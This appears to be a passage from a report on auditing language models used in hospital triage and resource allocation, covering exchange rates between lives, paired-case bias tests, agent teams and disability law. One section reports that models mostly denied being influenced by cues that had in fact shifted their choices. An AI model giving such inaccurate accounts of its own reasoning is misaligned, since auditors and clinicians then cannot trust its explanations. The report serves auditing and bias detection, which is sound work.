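The paper's lead author replied that the ratios had barely changed when the team described the people as ones "who would otherwise die", which implies that only one group survives. The critic answered that the released code appeared to plot results without those words, and that stating both consequences had clearly made a difference. On the malaria example, the lead author said that the experiment used terminal illness, which exists everywhere.

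The lead author also agreed that a model has no single utility function and reported that letting the models reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to one. This is reassuring for anyone who uses a model with reasoning switched on, but a hospital that switches reasoning off to save time or money may be using different weights from the ones its auditor measured.

### Whether the choices predict anything else

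Critics also objected that a person who must answer "A" or "B" will pick one even if the question seems absurd, and that the answer may not reflect what the person would do. A model that favors Japanese lives on a questionnaire might still weigh lives equally when asked to compare two charities. The lead author replied that attitudes matter even without evidence of action. Most people would worry about someone who professed hatred of a country, even if that person had never harmed anyone from there.

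Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models write better when the result could bring about an outcome they prefer. The utilities they fitted for seven models predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. If the entry won, a sponsor would pay for an outcome the model had ranked high or low. A panel of other models compared the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake.

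The entries written for high-ranked outcomes won 51.2% of the comparisons, no better than chance. The prospect of saving 1,000 lives did not improve the writing either. A direct instruction to try hard raised the win rate to 76.8%, so the panel could detect better work. Entries that would fund something harmful won 40.5% of their comparisons against entries with no sponsor.

This is strong evidence against treating the measured utilities as goals that a model works toward, but weaker evidence about allocation, because choosing between two patients is much more like answering the questionnaire than writing an essay. Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Slama and others in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. An auditor should therefore treat a skewed exchange rate as a reason to test the deployed system,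 not as a measurement of how it treats patients.

### The same model in different contexts

If the utilities are a property of the model, they should stay the same when the task changes. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* with more than 1.2 million choices by five models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6. They asked the same questions as part of four writing tasks (a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a video script) and also on their own. The models could reason briefly before choosing.

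The broad ordering of 50 outcomes hardly changed between contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96. For example, curing a disease ranks above owing money in almost any context. But 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank between at least two contexts, and the rankings of human lives in different regions were among the least stable. For Qwen3, the two most different rankings of those lives had a correlation of only 0.42. In a separate experiment on countries, changing the context altered choices much more often than paraphrasing the question did.

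Trhlik and colleagues' headline figure is a 2.47-fold shift in exchange rates. For each pair of outcomes, they divided one utility by the other in every context, then divided the largest ratio by the smallest. They took the median across pairs and averaged it over the five models. The figure compares utilities, not numbers of people, so it does not mean that 10 American lives per Japanese life would become 24.7. In the invented example, the ratio of utilities is 1.0/0.6, or 1.7, while the exchange rate in lives is 2.2. A ratio of utilities also becomes unstable when the lower utility is close to zero, which may explain some of the most extreme shifts, where the largest ratio was dozens of times the smallest.

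Some changes are easy to interpret without a ratio. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one person's death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing the video script, and for none in the other three contexts.

Leaving out the context also affects the answers. For country preferences, all five models leaned further toward richer countries under the bare question than they did on average, and the bare question produced some of the most unusual utility rankings. Earlier studies used the bare question, but few people use a model that way.

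#### Pushing in both directions

Real prompts also contain pressure, such as a plea for a patient in a referral letter or a manager's comment about what other hospitals do. Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, measured the effect of pressure by asking models which of two groups to save from death, first with no cue and then with matching cues favoring each group. The groups differed in age, sex, wealth, nationality or handedness, and each had between one and ten members.

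A single cue shifted the choices by 15.0 percentage points on average. Repeating the test without a cue shifted them by only 1.1 points, so chance explains very little of the effect. More worryingly for an auditor, 44.4% of the conditions that looked neutral without a cue responded more strongly to pressure in one direction than in the other.

Suppose a model assigning hospital beds chooses a disabled patient over an equally sick nondisabled one 50% of the time. A plea for the disabled patient raises that to 55%, while a plea for the other patient lowers it to 20%. An audit that left out pleas would find no bias. But if families pleaded equally often for both kinds of patient, disabled patients would get fewer beds.

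Cues can also backfire. In the triage task, 17.7% of the statistically significant effects went in the opposite direction from the cue. When DeepSeek had to choose between saving five young people and six old ones, it usually saved the larger group, but a cue in favor of the old led it to save the young in six of eight trials. Cues against a model's existing preference backfired about twice as often as cues in favor of it (26.1% versus 13.1%). A hospital that tries to correct a bias by adding a sentence to the prompt therefore has to test whether the sentence works.

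Asking the model what influenced it can't replace that test. In 78% of answers to follow-up questions about the backfires, the model correctly identified the cue but denied that it had affected the choice. Reasoning weakened the effect of emotional appeals and of the user's stated preferences, but it greatly strengthened the effect of worked examples, which developers often put in prompts to show a model what they want.

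### What an hour of someone's time is worth

Most of these experiments concern lives, but everyday assistants make smaller trade-offs. He, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time*, asked five models whether a user should accept a payment for a 60-minute delay to an appointment. They varied only the user's country, across all 193 United Nations members, and the payment, which rose in small steps from $1 to $25. They took the payment at which a model's answer changed from no to yes as its value for the hour.

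All five models set the highest average price for Europe, and most set the lowest for Africa. Averaged across models, the price of an hour was $12.20 in Europe and $7.50 in Africa. GLM-5.2's averages were $6.30 and $1.10, a ratio of almost six to one. Its true gap could be larger, because the lowest possible offer was $1 and its African average was close to that.

The prices alone are not enough to show that these models give African users less weight, because a lower price may reflect lower wages. Differences in average income explained more than 80% of the variation between countries for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. If one person earns $10 a day and another earns $100, a payment of $2 is a larger share of the first person's income than $10 is of the second's. Auditing past decisions raised the same problem, since an auditor could not separate a low weight from a belief about benefit. Whatever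 the reason for the lower prices, an assistant that used them to negotiate for its users would settle for less on behalf of people in poor countries, and an airline that used them to decide whose flight to delay would make those people wait more often.

The prices were also sensitive to wording. Under one of three paraphrases, Mistral Large 3 gave $25 for every country. He et al. treat income and the other benchmarks as reference points, not as the correct answer.

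In the forced choices, GPT-4o ranked Nigerian lives above American ones, while these newer models generally put the lowest price on an hour of an African's time. The results come from different models, so they don't contradict each other, but they show why an auditor cannot assume that a group's weight measured with one kind of benefit applies to another.

### Allocating work a hundred times

A single choice cannot show whether a model spreads help around over time, so *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models by having each hand out tasks over roughly 100 rounds. The recipients were 12 smaller language models of very different ability, standing in for workers, and getting a task counted as a benefit. If a recipient failed, the allocating model could give the task to another.

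The benchmark measures efficiency by successes divided by cost and inequality by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone gets the same number of tasks and approaches 1 when one recipient gets them all. The overall score is

$$(1 - \text{Gini}) \times \text{return on investment}$$

so an allocator needs some of both. The researchers also ran simple rules for comparison.

| Allocator | Equality (1 − Gini) | Return | Score |
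|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324, the best model | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| GPT-5-High, the lowest-scoring model | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |
| Choose at random | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| Choose whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| Choose among those with the highest returns so far | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the models are utilitarian, meaning that they favor total output over equality. Comparing the models with the simple rules suggests that they may instead have distributed tasks poorly. Every model distributed tasks less equally than random choice did, but the most efficient model achieved a return of only 69.46, far below the 122.19 of the rule that pursued returns. The models thus gave up a lot of equality for little efficiency. Two of the simple rules outscored every model, and random choice would have ranked sixth.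 A fourth rule, a compromise between returns and wider participation, scored below every model. The models kept only the last three rounds of history, which may have made it harder for them to follow the recipients' records.

A more basic limit for an auditor of welfare weights is that the benchmark's Gini coefficient cannot show whether a model favors one group. If four recipients get 25, 5, 5 and 5 tasks, the coefficient is 0.375 whoever gets the 25. The auditor would have to label the recipients and count the tasks by group.

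Repetition is still worth copying, because a slight preference can have a large cumulative effect. Suppose a model gives disabled patients a weight of 0.95 and nondisabled patients a weight of 1, and always chooses the patient with the higher weighted benefit. If it makes 100 choices between a disabled and a nondisabled patient with equal expected benefit, it will choose the nondisabled patient every time. Even an exchange rate close to one can therefore put disabled patients at a large disadvantage when many cases are close to ties.

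### A protocol for auditors

Most of these experiments compared nationalities, races, religions, ages or sexes, so an auditor studying disability has to write new cases. These can vary the benefit the hospital cares about instead of the number of people. For instance, the auditor can fix one patient's gain in survival at 30 percentage points and vary the other's until the model chooses each patient half the time. If that happens at 40 points, the relative weight on the second patient is 30/40, or 0.75, and there is no need to fit a logarithmic curve. Stating both gains also limits the effect of the model's own assumptions about prognosis, though the model may not rely fully on the stated numbers.

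The rest of the procedure follows from the problems above.

1. Use the deployed system's full prompt, record format and reasoning setting, and state what happens to the patient who is not chosen. Record the model version and the date, because providers can change a model without notice.
2. Run every case in both orders and keep the results separate. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), a study of hotel-style choices, found order bias in all the models it analyzed, and smaller models were so erratic that the researchers could not fit a choice model to their answers.
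3. Run the cases again with a third option, such as tossing a coin. A model that always picks the first patient may be indifferent, as the lead author of *Utility Engineering* suggested, or may simply favor whoever comes first. If it picks the coin when the patients are equal, the hospital could build a lottery into the system.
4. Add the kinds of text that real records contain, including pleas for each patient in turn.
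5. Repeat the whole test without changes, to measure how much the answers vary by chance.
6. Report the range of weights, with the wording that produced each one.

Here are invented results in which the nondisabled patient always gains 30 points. The middle columns give the gain the disabled patient needs to have an even chance of getting the bed. The last column gives the implied weight on the disabled patient, as a geometric mean over the two orders.

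| Wording | Disabled patient first | Disabled patient second | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed prompt | 30 | 40 | 0.87 |
| With a plea for the disabled patient | 25 | 33 | 1.04 |
| With a plea for the other patient | 50 | 60 | 0.55 |
| Bare question | 25 | 30 | 1.10 |

Under the deployed prompt, the disabled patient's weight relative to the other patient's is 1.00 when the disabled patient comes first and 0.75 when the other patient does. Coming first therefore multiplies a patient's weight by about 1.15, and disability multiplies it by 0.87. The hospital can remove the order effect by running each case in both orders, but the disability effect would remain.

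A plea for the disabled patient raises the weight by about a fifth, while a plea for the other patient lowers it by more than a third. If the hospital's records contain such pleas, the auditor should report a range of 0.55 to 1.04, with a weight of 0.87 when there is no plea. An auditor who asked only the bare question would have reported 1.10 and concluded that the model slightly favors disabled patients.

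## Testing triage models with paired cases

Estimating exchange rates takes thousands of invented choices, but hospitals often have a simpler question: would the model have treated this patient differently if one fact about them had been different? A paired-case test answers it by giving the model two versions of a case that share every clinical fact and differ in one descriptor. In an early large test, Omar, Soffer and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 demographic variations (*Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*). The models' recommendations on triage, testing and treatment differed in ways that the clinical facts didn't justify.

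### Counting the flips

The test comes in two formats. In a rating test, the model rates the urgency of one version at a time, usually on the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (needs immediate life-saving treatment) to 5 (needs no tests or other resources). In a head-to-head test, the model picks one of two patients, and the auditor swaps their order, as with the earlier forced choices. In both formats, the auditor also needs to repeat identical prompts.

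Suppose an auditor takes 1,000 emergency records and makes two versions of each, one with an added note stating that the patient uses a wheelchair and the other with a note stating that the patient walks unaided.

| Result | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Same urgency level | 880 |
| Wheelchair version rated less urgent | 80 |
| Wheelchair version rated more urgent | 40 |

The flip rate, the share of pairs in which the two levels differ, is 12%. The direction ratio is 80 to 40, or 2 to 1. The net effect is the difference between the two kinds of flip as a share of all pairs. If $b$ pairs go against the group, $c$ go in its favor and $n$ is the total, the net effect and its 95% range are

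$$\frac{b-c}{n} \;\pm\; 1.96\,\frac{\sqrt{\,b+c-(b-c)^2/n\,}}{n}$$

Here that is 4 percentage points, with a range of 1.9 to 6.1.

If identical prompts give different levels 7% of the time, noise could account for more than half of the flips. But noise should not favor either version, so it should add about equally to the 80 and the 40 and leave the net effect unchanged. The net effect is therefore the better measure of bias, and the flip rate mostly measures how unstable the decisions are.

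The flip rate and the direction of the flips can rank models differently. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) built 9,346 pairs from the records of a Boston emergency department by swapping each patient's sex and first name, then collected 374,275 answers from five models under four kinds of prompt. Nemotron-3-Super had the highest flip rate, 43.8%, but its flips were nearly balanced, with 0.92 against women for every one against men. DeepSeek-V3.1 rated the female version less urgent 2.15 times as often as the male version. A calibration check would have missed this problem, because DeepSeek's ratings were well calibrated against actual hospital admissions for both sexes. Calibration compares men with different women, so it doesn't test whether the same patient would be rated differently if only their sex and name changed.

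Removing name, age and sex from the prompt cut Gemini-3-Flash's flip rate from 11.7% to 0.5%, about the rate for identical prompts. It only slightly reduced the model's agreement with the triage levels staff had assigned. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced that agreement for all five and increased flips for four. Reasoning had brought exchange rates closer to one in the forced-choice tests, but a hospital can't assume that it will also help with triage.

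Unstable answers are a problem even when they favor nobody. If a model's preferences among three patients are circular, any ranking has to overrule one of its choices. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, measure this with a coefficient of consistency,

$$\zeta = 1 - \frac{T}{T_{\max}}$$

where $T$ is the number of circular trios and $T_{\max}$ is the most there could be. Five patients form ten trios, of which at most five can be circular, so a single circular trio gives a coefficient of 0.8. In tests on emergency triage and homeless services, Llama was the most consistent within a run, while Qwen's rankings changed least from one run to the next. Neither measure can detect bias, because a model that always puts disabled patients last would score perfectly on both.

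Nurses can't assess the same patient twice, once as a man and once as a woman. *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* (2025) therefore trains a language model to imitate an emergency department's triage staff, then changes the patients' sex. Young and Matthews cite a study of more than 150,000 admissions in Bordeaux in which the female versions of patients got a lower severity score about 2.1% more often. An auditor can use such a result as a benchmark for the model that would replace the staff, but the result depends on how faithfully the first model imitates them.

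### A model that favors disadvantaged patients

*Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model* (Gandhi and Balas, 2026) reports an October 2025 experiment in which a GPT-5 chat model from OpenAI made 30,618 choices between two patients. The seven scenarios included allocating a specialist appointment, home monitoring and a grant for rehabilitation technology. The prompt stated that both patients had identical need, prognosis and expected benefit. The patients differed in at least two of eight social attributes, and a regression estimated each attribute's effect. The figures below are the estimated chances of being selected over an otherwise identical patient, averaged over both orders of presenting the pair.

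| Patient | Compared with | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | White | 80.7% |
| Black | White | 66.3% |
| Asian | White | 62.8% |
| Woman | Man | 56.8% |
| Unemployed | Hourly worker | 47.4% |
| Aged 90 | Aged 60 | 41.1% |
| Major donor to the hospital | Non-donor | 32.0% |
| High-status occupation | Hourly worker | 30.5% |

The model chose the patient listed first in 76.6% of comparisons, and this order bias makes the other effects look smaller. The odds ratio for Indigenous patients was 16.5, which would turn an even chance of being chosen into about 94% if order didn't matter. They were chosen only 80.7% of the time on average, mainly because of the order bias.

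Other features of the design probably exaggerate the effects. The model couldn't toss a coin or refer the case to a doctor, so it had to break every tie, and a social detail was one of the few things it could use. It also gave each patient a priority score, and Indigenous patients scored about 17 points out of 100 higher than White patients. That gap suggests the model was doing more than breaking ties, although it may have written scores to match its choices. In the scenario about financial support, the prompt had not held financial need equal, so the model may have inferred from a patient's occupation who needed money.

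The stated benefits were always equal, so the percentages are not welfare weights. They don't measure how much extra benefit a White patient would need to be chosen equally often.

Many of the groups this model favored often get worse care from people, so an auditor may wonder whether the preference is a fault. Gandhi and Balas point out that prioritarian ethics, which gives extra weight to benefits for the worst-off, could support some of it. The University of Pittsburgh's 2021 triage policy similarly favored patients from highly disadvantaged neighborhoods by subtracting a point from their scores. But moving one patient up a queue moves another down, and the patients this model ranked lower had the same need.

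I think an auditor should report the preference whichever group it favors and compare it with the hospital's written policy. This model's choices would be hard to state as a policy. It favored hourly workers over executives but also over the unemployed, and it ranked 90-year-olds below 60-year-olds even when the younger patients stood to gain no more than the older ones. A hospital that wants to favor disadvantaged patients can state which patients it wants to favor and by how much, then test whether the model does that.

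### Psychiatric history and other stigmatizing details

Real records contain details that are harder to classify as irrelevant. UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) describes a study led by the emergency physician Philip Jarrett that used records from emergency departments at Stanford and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. The researchers paired patients with similar initial severity and asked three open models which patient was more likely to deteriorate. All three did well above chance. The researchers then added details such as psychiatric history, drug use or frequent emergency visits, and looked for cases where a model lowered the priority of the patient who had actually deteriorated.

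Frequent visits and a history of psychiatric emergencies had some of the strongest effects on triage priority. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) reports that homelessness, age and substance use also caused harmful changes in priority, but race, language and insurance did not.

Some of the wordings compared in the study differ in medical meaning as well as tone. A doctor might reasonably respond differently to "Active IV drug use, heroin, last use today" than to "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy". Using real outcomes reduces this problem, because lowering the priority of a patient who then deteriorates is a mistake whatever the reason. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial Intolerance* that one sentence of stigmatizing language in a clinical note was enough to shift models' decisions, and that more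 of it had a larger effect.

In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested ten open models on 352 children's emergency visits. They added one phrase at a time and told the models to ignore social details, explicitly listing psychiatric history among them. Across all the phrases, 41% of ratings changed for MedGemma-27B-IT (a medical model), 16% for the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, and 5% for a version of Qwen that the researchers had trained on triage cases. The table shows how the phrases about psychiatric history affected the ratings from the two versions of Qwen.

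| Model | Added phrase | Less urgent | More urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | No psychiatric history | 10.2% | 2.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Psychiatric diagnosis and past hospitalization | 1.7% | 14.2% |
| Triage-trained version | No psychiatric history | 6.8% | 0.9% |
| Triage-trained version | Psychiatric diagnosis and past hospitalization | 3.4% | 4.8% |

Even adding "no psychiatric history" to a case changed the ratings, so an auditor should compare cases that mention a psychiatric history with cases that rule one out, not with cases that leave it unmentioned. By that comparison, a psychiatric history raised urgency by a net 20 percentage points in the original model and 7 in the trained one. In the UT Southwestern study, it often lowered priority. The patients and tasks differed, so an auditor can't assume that a bias will keep the same direction when a model moves from rating children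 one at a time to choosing between two patients.

Every paired-case audit needs a control that adds facts that should matter, because a model that ignored all added text would have a flip rate of zero and be useless. When Aljohani and colleagues added that the child was having a seizure, the trained model raised the urgency every time and the original did so in 86% of cases.

KillBench, a benchmark from White Circle, gives a single model life-or-death triage decisions and varies nationality, religion, body type and other details unrelated to severity. *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias or Help Catch It?* (Arslan, 2026) reuses this design and reports that KillBench found measurable bias that varied substantially between models.

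### What is known about disability

The only disabilities in these triage tests are psychiatric conditions and, if an auditor counts them, substance use disorders. The GPT-5 audit had no disability attribute, EQUITRIAGE swapped the patient's sex, and the attributes Arslan lists for KillBench include body type but not disability. An auditor who wants to know how a model ranks patients who are deaf, use wheelchairs or have intellectual disabilities will have to write those cases.

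*AccessEval* (Panda, Agarwal and Patel, 2025) covered nine types of disability, but in ordinary questions instead of allocation decisions. It paired 234 neutral questions with 2,106 versions that mentioned a disability, and tested 21 models on them. For example, one pair was about how parents can support children's education at home, with and without the words "with vision impairments". Another model graded the answers. Depending on the model tested, 23% to 57% of the answers to the disability versions scored at least 5% worse than the answers to the neutral versions. Typical errors included suggesting wheelchairs to blind people and text-to-speech software to deaf people. Answers about hearing, speech and mobility were affected most.

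Those percentages count the answers that got worse but not the ones that got better, so they aren't net effects. Questions about a specific disability may also be harder to answer. Still, significance tests showed that one model, Llama 3.1 8B, gave worse answers on average. A hospital has reason to worry about a model that confuses blindness with a mobility impairment, but the results don't show which patients it would prioritize.

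Writing new disability cases takes more thought than swapping a name, because sometimes the decision should change. If a deaf patient has a kidney stone, deafness should make no difference. But a lifelong disability can lower a patient's coma score and make their SOFA score too high. A model that predicts the same chance of survival for that patient with and without a note about the disability repeats SOFA's mistake, yet it would pass a test that flags only changed predictions. Removing the note from the model's input would make the mistake unavoidable. The auditor therefore needs some cases in which the disability is irrelevant and others in which doctors have agreed beforehand which way the decision should change.

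### Triage by a team of agents

Hospitals may also divide a decision among several copies of a model, called agents, and have one check another's work. Arslan used GPT-4o-mini agents to simulate a disaster with scarce beds and 2,304 pairs of patients. A single agent handled half the pairs, and a team of nine handled the rest, with four assessing patients, three allocating beds and two auditing the decisions. The two patients got different outcomes in 6.9% of pairs with one agent and 6.1% with nine, a gap that could easily be chance. Arslan counts every pair with different outcomes as bias, although some may come from randomness in the model's answers.

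The separate auditors were still useful, flagging 7% to 62% of decisions depending on the rule they were checking, while an agent that checked its own decisions flagged fewer than 1%. But when auditors could do only one review per time step, the share of cases they reviewed fell from 100% to 66%, and 44% of the biased outcomes went unnoticed, up from 18%. They judged the cases they did review about as well as before. Reviewing the riskiest decisions first raised coverage to 92%. A hospital with an automated checker should therefore record how many decisions the checker reviews.

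Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, studied agents that discuss each case. They tested five models on 120 real emergency cases, using teams of five copies of the same model. The agents rated each case separately and debated it for two rounds, and then a final step combined their ratings. The researchers tried four layouts, in which agents could read everyone's ratings, only their neighbors', only the previous agent's, or those passed through a central agent.

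In all 20 combinations, the team rated the Black version of the patient more urgent on average than the White version, by 0.02 to 0.07 urgency levels. A gap of 0.07 is equivalent to moving 7 in every 100 Black patients up one level. Ordinary checks would have missed the gap because the teams were about equally accurate for both versions. In a rerun with two of the models, the researchers read 1,983 explanations for decisions that differed by race, and none mentioned race.

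A paired test of the individual agents would have caught this bias, since 6% to 11% of their first answers already differed by race. The results for sex are closer to a case where each agent passes the test but the team is biased. Single models showed no sex bias, but a preference for giving men more imaging appeared in ten cases during debates through a central agent. The preference was gone by the final decision, so it would not have changed anyone's care.

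Wang and colleagues also conclude that every model has at least one layout that widens the race gap. The evidence for this conclusion is weaker. The agents give their first answers before any discussion, so the layout can't affect them, yet Mistral's gap in those answers ranged from 0.02 to 0.09 across the four layouts. Chance alone could therefore explain many of the differences between layouts.

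Late corrections didn't work because the earlier ratings already reflected race. Telling the final step to be fair, or deleting every mention of race from what it read, changed the gap by no more than about 0.02 levels. Asking every agent to correct its own bias widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations. Removing race from the record before any agent saw it necessarily eliminated the gap and hardly affected accuracy. The researchers prefer to give each agent a different version of the patient. This reduced disagreement by race within the team by 67% to 94% when all the agents could read each other's ratings, but deleting a detail at the start is simpler if it has no medical use.

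### When a swapped label misleads

The cue used to signal a patient's group can create an apparent bias. In the pain study by Young and Matthews, the Gemma 3 model gave slightly lower pain ratings to patients with names typical of White men than to those with names typical of any other group. The study used two names for each group, and nearly all of the difference came from one White man's name, Greg Baker, while the other, Todd Walsh, got ratings similar to those of the other groups. If Greg Baker had been the only White man's name, the study would have seemed to show a bias against White men. Across 17 models and 1,386 comparisons, no difference by race or sex remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. An audit for disability bias should likewise use several cues, such as a diagnosis, a piece of equipment and a description of what the person can do, and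 report the results for each separately.

A paired test that only adds a phrase such as "disabled" to a typical record also leaves out the medical history that can come with a disability. Someone who has been disabled for years may have a long medication list, many past visits and notes by dozens of clinicians. A model that ignores the word "disabled" but lowers the priority of frequent visitors will pass the test and still put many disabled patients at a disadvantage. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) varied 32 indirect details of this kind and found discrimination through them. Auditors therefore still need to compare real patients, even when the paired results show no bias.

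Averages can hide large effects that go in opposite directions. In the children's triage test, the added phrases changed 41% of GPT-OSS-120B's ratings, but they raised urgency about as often as they lowered it, so the average rating moved by less than a hundredth of a level. Effects on different groups can also cancel out. If a model rates Black women more urgent and Black men less urgent, the average effect of race may be zero. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tested sex and race together for this reason. An auditor could similarly break down the effect of a disability by age, sex and presenting illness.

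Finally, the same added fact can have a different effect later in a conversation. In *Same Facts, Different Updates*, Gibson, Crosse and colleagues (2026) asked four models to divide priority between two patients, then asked again after adding a sentence about an attribute such as sex or income. The model either saw its earlier answer or started afresh. The effect of the added sentence differed significantly between the two setups in 16 of 32 combinations of model and attribute. If doctors will add details and ask the model to reconsider, the auditor has to test it that way too.

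## Judging the findings against the law

Paired cases and replays can show that a system gives disabled people less weight, but whether that is illegal depends on the cause. The system gave patient F, who is disabled, 0.48 times as much weight as patient E because of a quality score of 0.8, a deduction for five extra bed-days, and an underestimate of F's chance of survival. American law treats each of these factors differently, so a lawyer needs to see them separately.

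### Three legal questions

Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973, the oldest of the main statutes, forbids federally funded programs to exclude an "otherwise qualified" person, deny them benefits or discriminate against them solely because of a disability. It covers nearly every American hospital, because nearly all receive federal money through Medicare or Medicaid. The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 (ADA) imposes similar duties on state and local governments and on private hospitals, whether or not they receive federal money. Both laws also protect people wrongly regarded as disabled, so a patient with a mistaken diagnosis code may have a claim.

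An audit finding usually raises one of three questions under these laws.

| Audit finding | Legal question | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The disability itself changes the decision | Did the hospital treat a qualified person worse because of a disability? | Survival of the people excluded, or the net effect in paired cases |
| A rule that never mentions disability leaves more disabled people without help | Do disabled people still have meaningful access to the benefit? | Access by group, and what the rule guarantees to everyone |
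| A measurement or procedure goes wrong for people with a certain disability | Did the hospital refuse a reasonable modification? | Scores with and without a correction, and the cost of correcting them |

Exclusion cases often involve a dispute over the word "qualified". A hospital can refuse a ventilator to someone it could not help. The auditor's test, which switches off a filter and scores the people it removed, therefore also provides legal evidence. If many of them rank above the cutoff, the hospital will struggle to argue that they were unqualified. The ADA's regulations also forbid eligibility criteria that tend to screen out disabled people, unless the criteria are necessary.

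Paired-case results belong in the first row even if nobody programmed the model to consider disability. If two records differ only in a note about a wheelchair and the model rates the patient with the note as less urgent, the disability caused the difference. Plaintiffs seeking damages generally have to show intent, but most federal appeals courts accept deliberate indifference, which means knowing that a violation is likely and failing to act. A hospital that ignores an audit report could therefore be in a worse legal position than one that never commissioned an audit.

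The third row covers errors like the one in the coma scale. A hospital must make reasonable changes for disabled people but does not have to make "fundamental" ones. That limit comes from *Southeastern Community College v. Davis* (1979), in which a nursing program applicant with a serious hearing disability wanted full-time supervision around patients and permission to skip clinical courses. The Supreme Court held that the college did not have to admit the applicant, because those changes would have altered the essential nature of its program. Recording a patient's usual speech and movement before scoring them is a much smaller change.

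Extending a ventilator trial from 10 days to 14 is a harder case because other patients may be waiting. With a steady queue of short-stay patients, each ventilator-day saved an average of 0.12 lives, so giving one patient four more days would mean 0.48 fewer survivors among the others. If that patient has a 60% chance of survival with the extra days and none without them, the extension still saves more lives on average than it loses. Courts don't use this formula, but a hospital that refuses the extension should at least know these numbers.

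### A neutral limit that survived

The leading case on neutral rules is *Alexander v. Choate* (1985). In 1980 Tennessee expected its Medicaid program, which pays for poor people's health care, to cost $42 million more than its budget of $388 million. Its proposed savings included cutting the hospital days it would cover from 20 a year to 14. Medicaid patients sued under Section 504. In the previous fiscal year, 27.4% of the disabled patients who used hospital services had needed more than 14 days, compared with 7.8% of the others. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the limit.

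The result depended on how the Court defined the benefit. The Court defined it as a package of services that included 14 days in hospital, which was equally available to everyone. If it had defined the benefit as adequate health care, the 14-day limit would have given disabled people less of it. The Court also refused to make Tennessee adopt a different kind of limit, even if that would have met the budget with less harm to disabled people. An auditor who finds a less harmful rule that saves just as much money has therefore not shown that the existing rule is illegal.

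The Court ruled that a program may not define its benefit in a way that denies qualified disabled people meaningful access. A hospital therefore can't use this reasoning to build discrimination into its definition, for example by describing the benefit as "beds for patients who recover quickly".

The evidence in the case also shows how much the choice of statistic matters. The trial court found that 14 days would fully cover 95% of disabled people eligible for Tennessee Medicaid. That is compatible with the 27.4% figure, which counts only people who used hospital services. The size of the disparity also depends on how it is measured. With a 19-day limit, 16.9% of disabled patients and 4.2% of others would have needed more days. The gap would have shrunk from 19.6 percentage points to 12.7, but the ratio would have risen from 3.5 to 4.0. An auditor should report both the gap and the ratio,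 and state which group of people each percentage is based on.

The Court did not decide whether Section 504 covers unintended effects in general. Congress had blamed discrimination against disabled people mostly on "thoughtlessness and indifference", which was a good reason to think it does. Stairs, for example, keep wheelchair users out even though nobody builds them for that purpose. But the Court worried that agencies would have to study how every decision affects people with every kind of disability, so it only assumed that the law covers some unintended effects and held that it does not cover the one in this case. Federal appeals courts still disagree. The Sixth Circuit, which includes Tennessee, held in 2019 that Section 504 does not cover disparate impact, meaning the unequal effect of a neutral rule. The Ninth Circuit, in the West, allows disparate impact claims.

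*Choate* offers some support for counting bed-days against patient F, since a per-day penalty is neutral on its face. But Tennessee gave every patient the same 14 days, while a ranking can leave F with none. The Court also stressed that Tennessee's limit did not rely on any "test, judgment, or trait" that disabled people were less likely to satisfy. A prediction that F's disability will slow recovery looks much more like such a judgment. OCR persuaded several states to drop resource use from their triage plans, but those changes were negotiated, so the legal question remains open.

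The Court's worry about paperwork applies less to software, because an auditor can remove the charge and rerun a ranking in minutes. Finding enough disabled patients in the records is still difficult, as the replays of triage rules showed.

### Federal limits on QALYs

Federal opposition to quality scores became official policy with Oregon's Medicaid plan. Oregon wanted to cover more poor people by paying for fewer services, so a state commission ranked 709 pairs of conditions and treatments and proposed to fund the first 587. The ranking drew on a telephone survey in which residents rated how bad various symptoms and limitations would be. In August 1992 Louis Sullivan, the federal health secretary, refused to approve the plan, and his department objected under the ADA that the survey reflected stereotypes about life with a disability and that the ranking valued disabled people's lives less.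 Oregon removed the quality-of-life ratings, and the next administration approved a revised plan in March 1993. No court ruled on the objection, so the federal response to Oregon's plan is a precedent only for federal policy.

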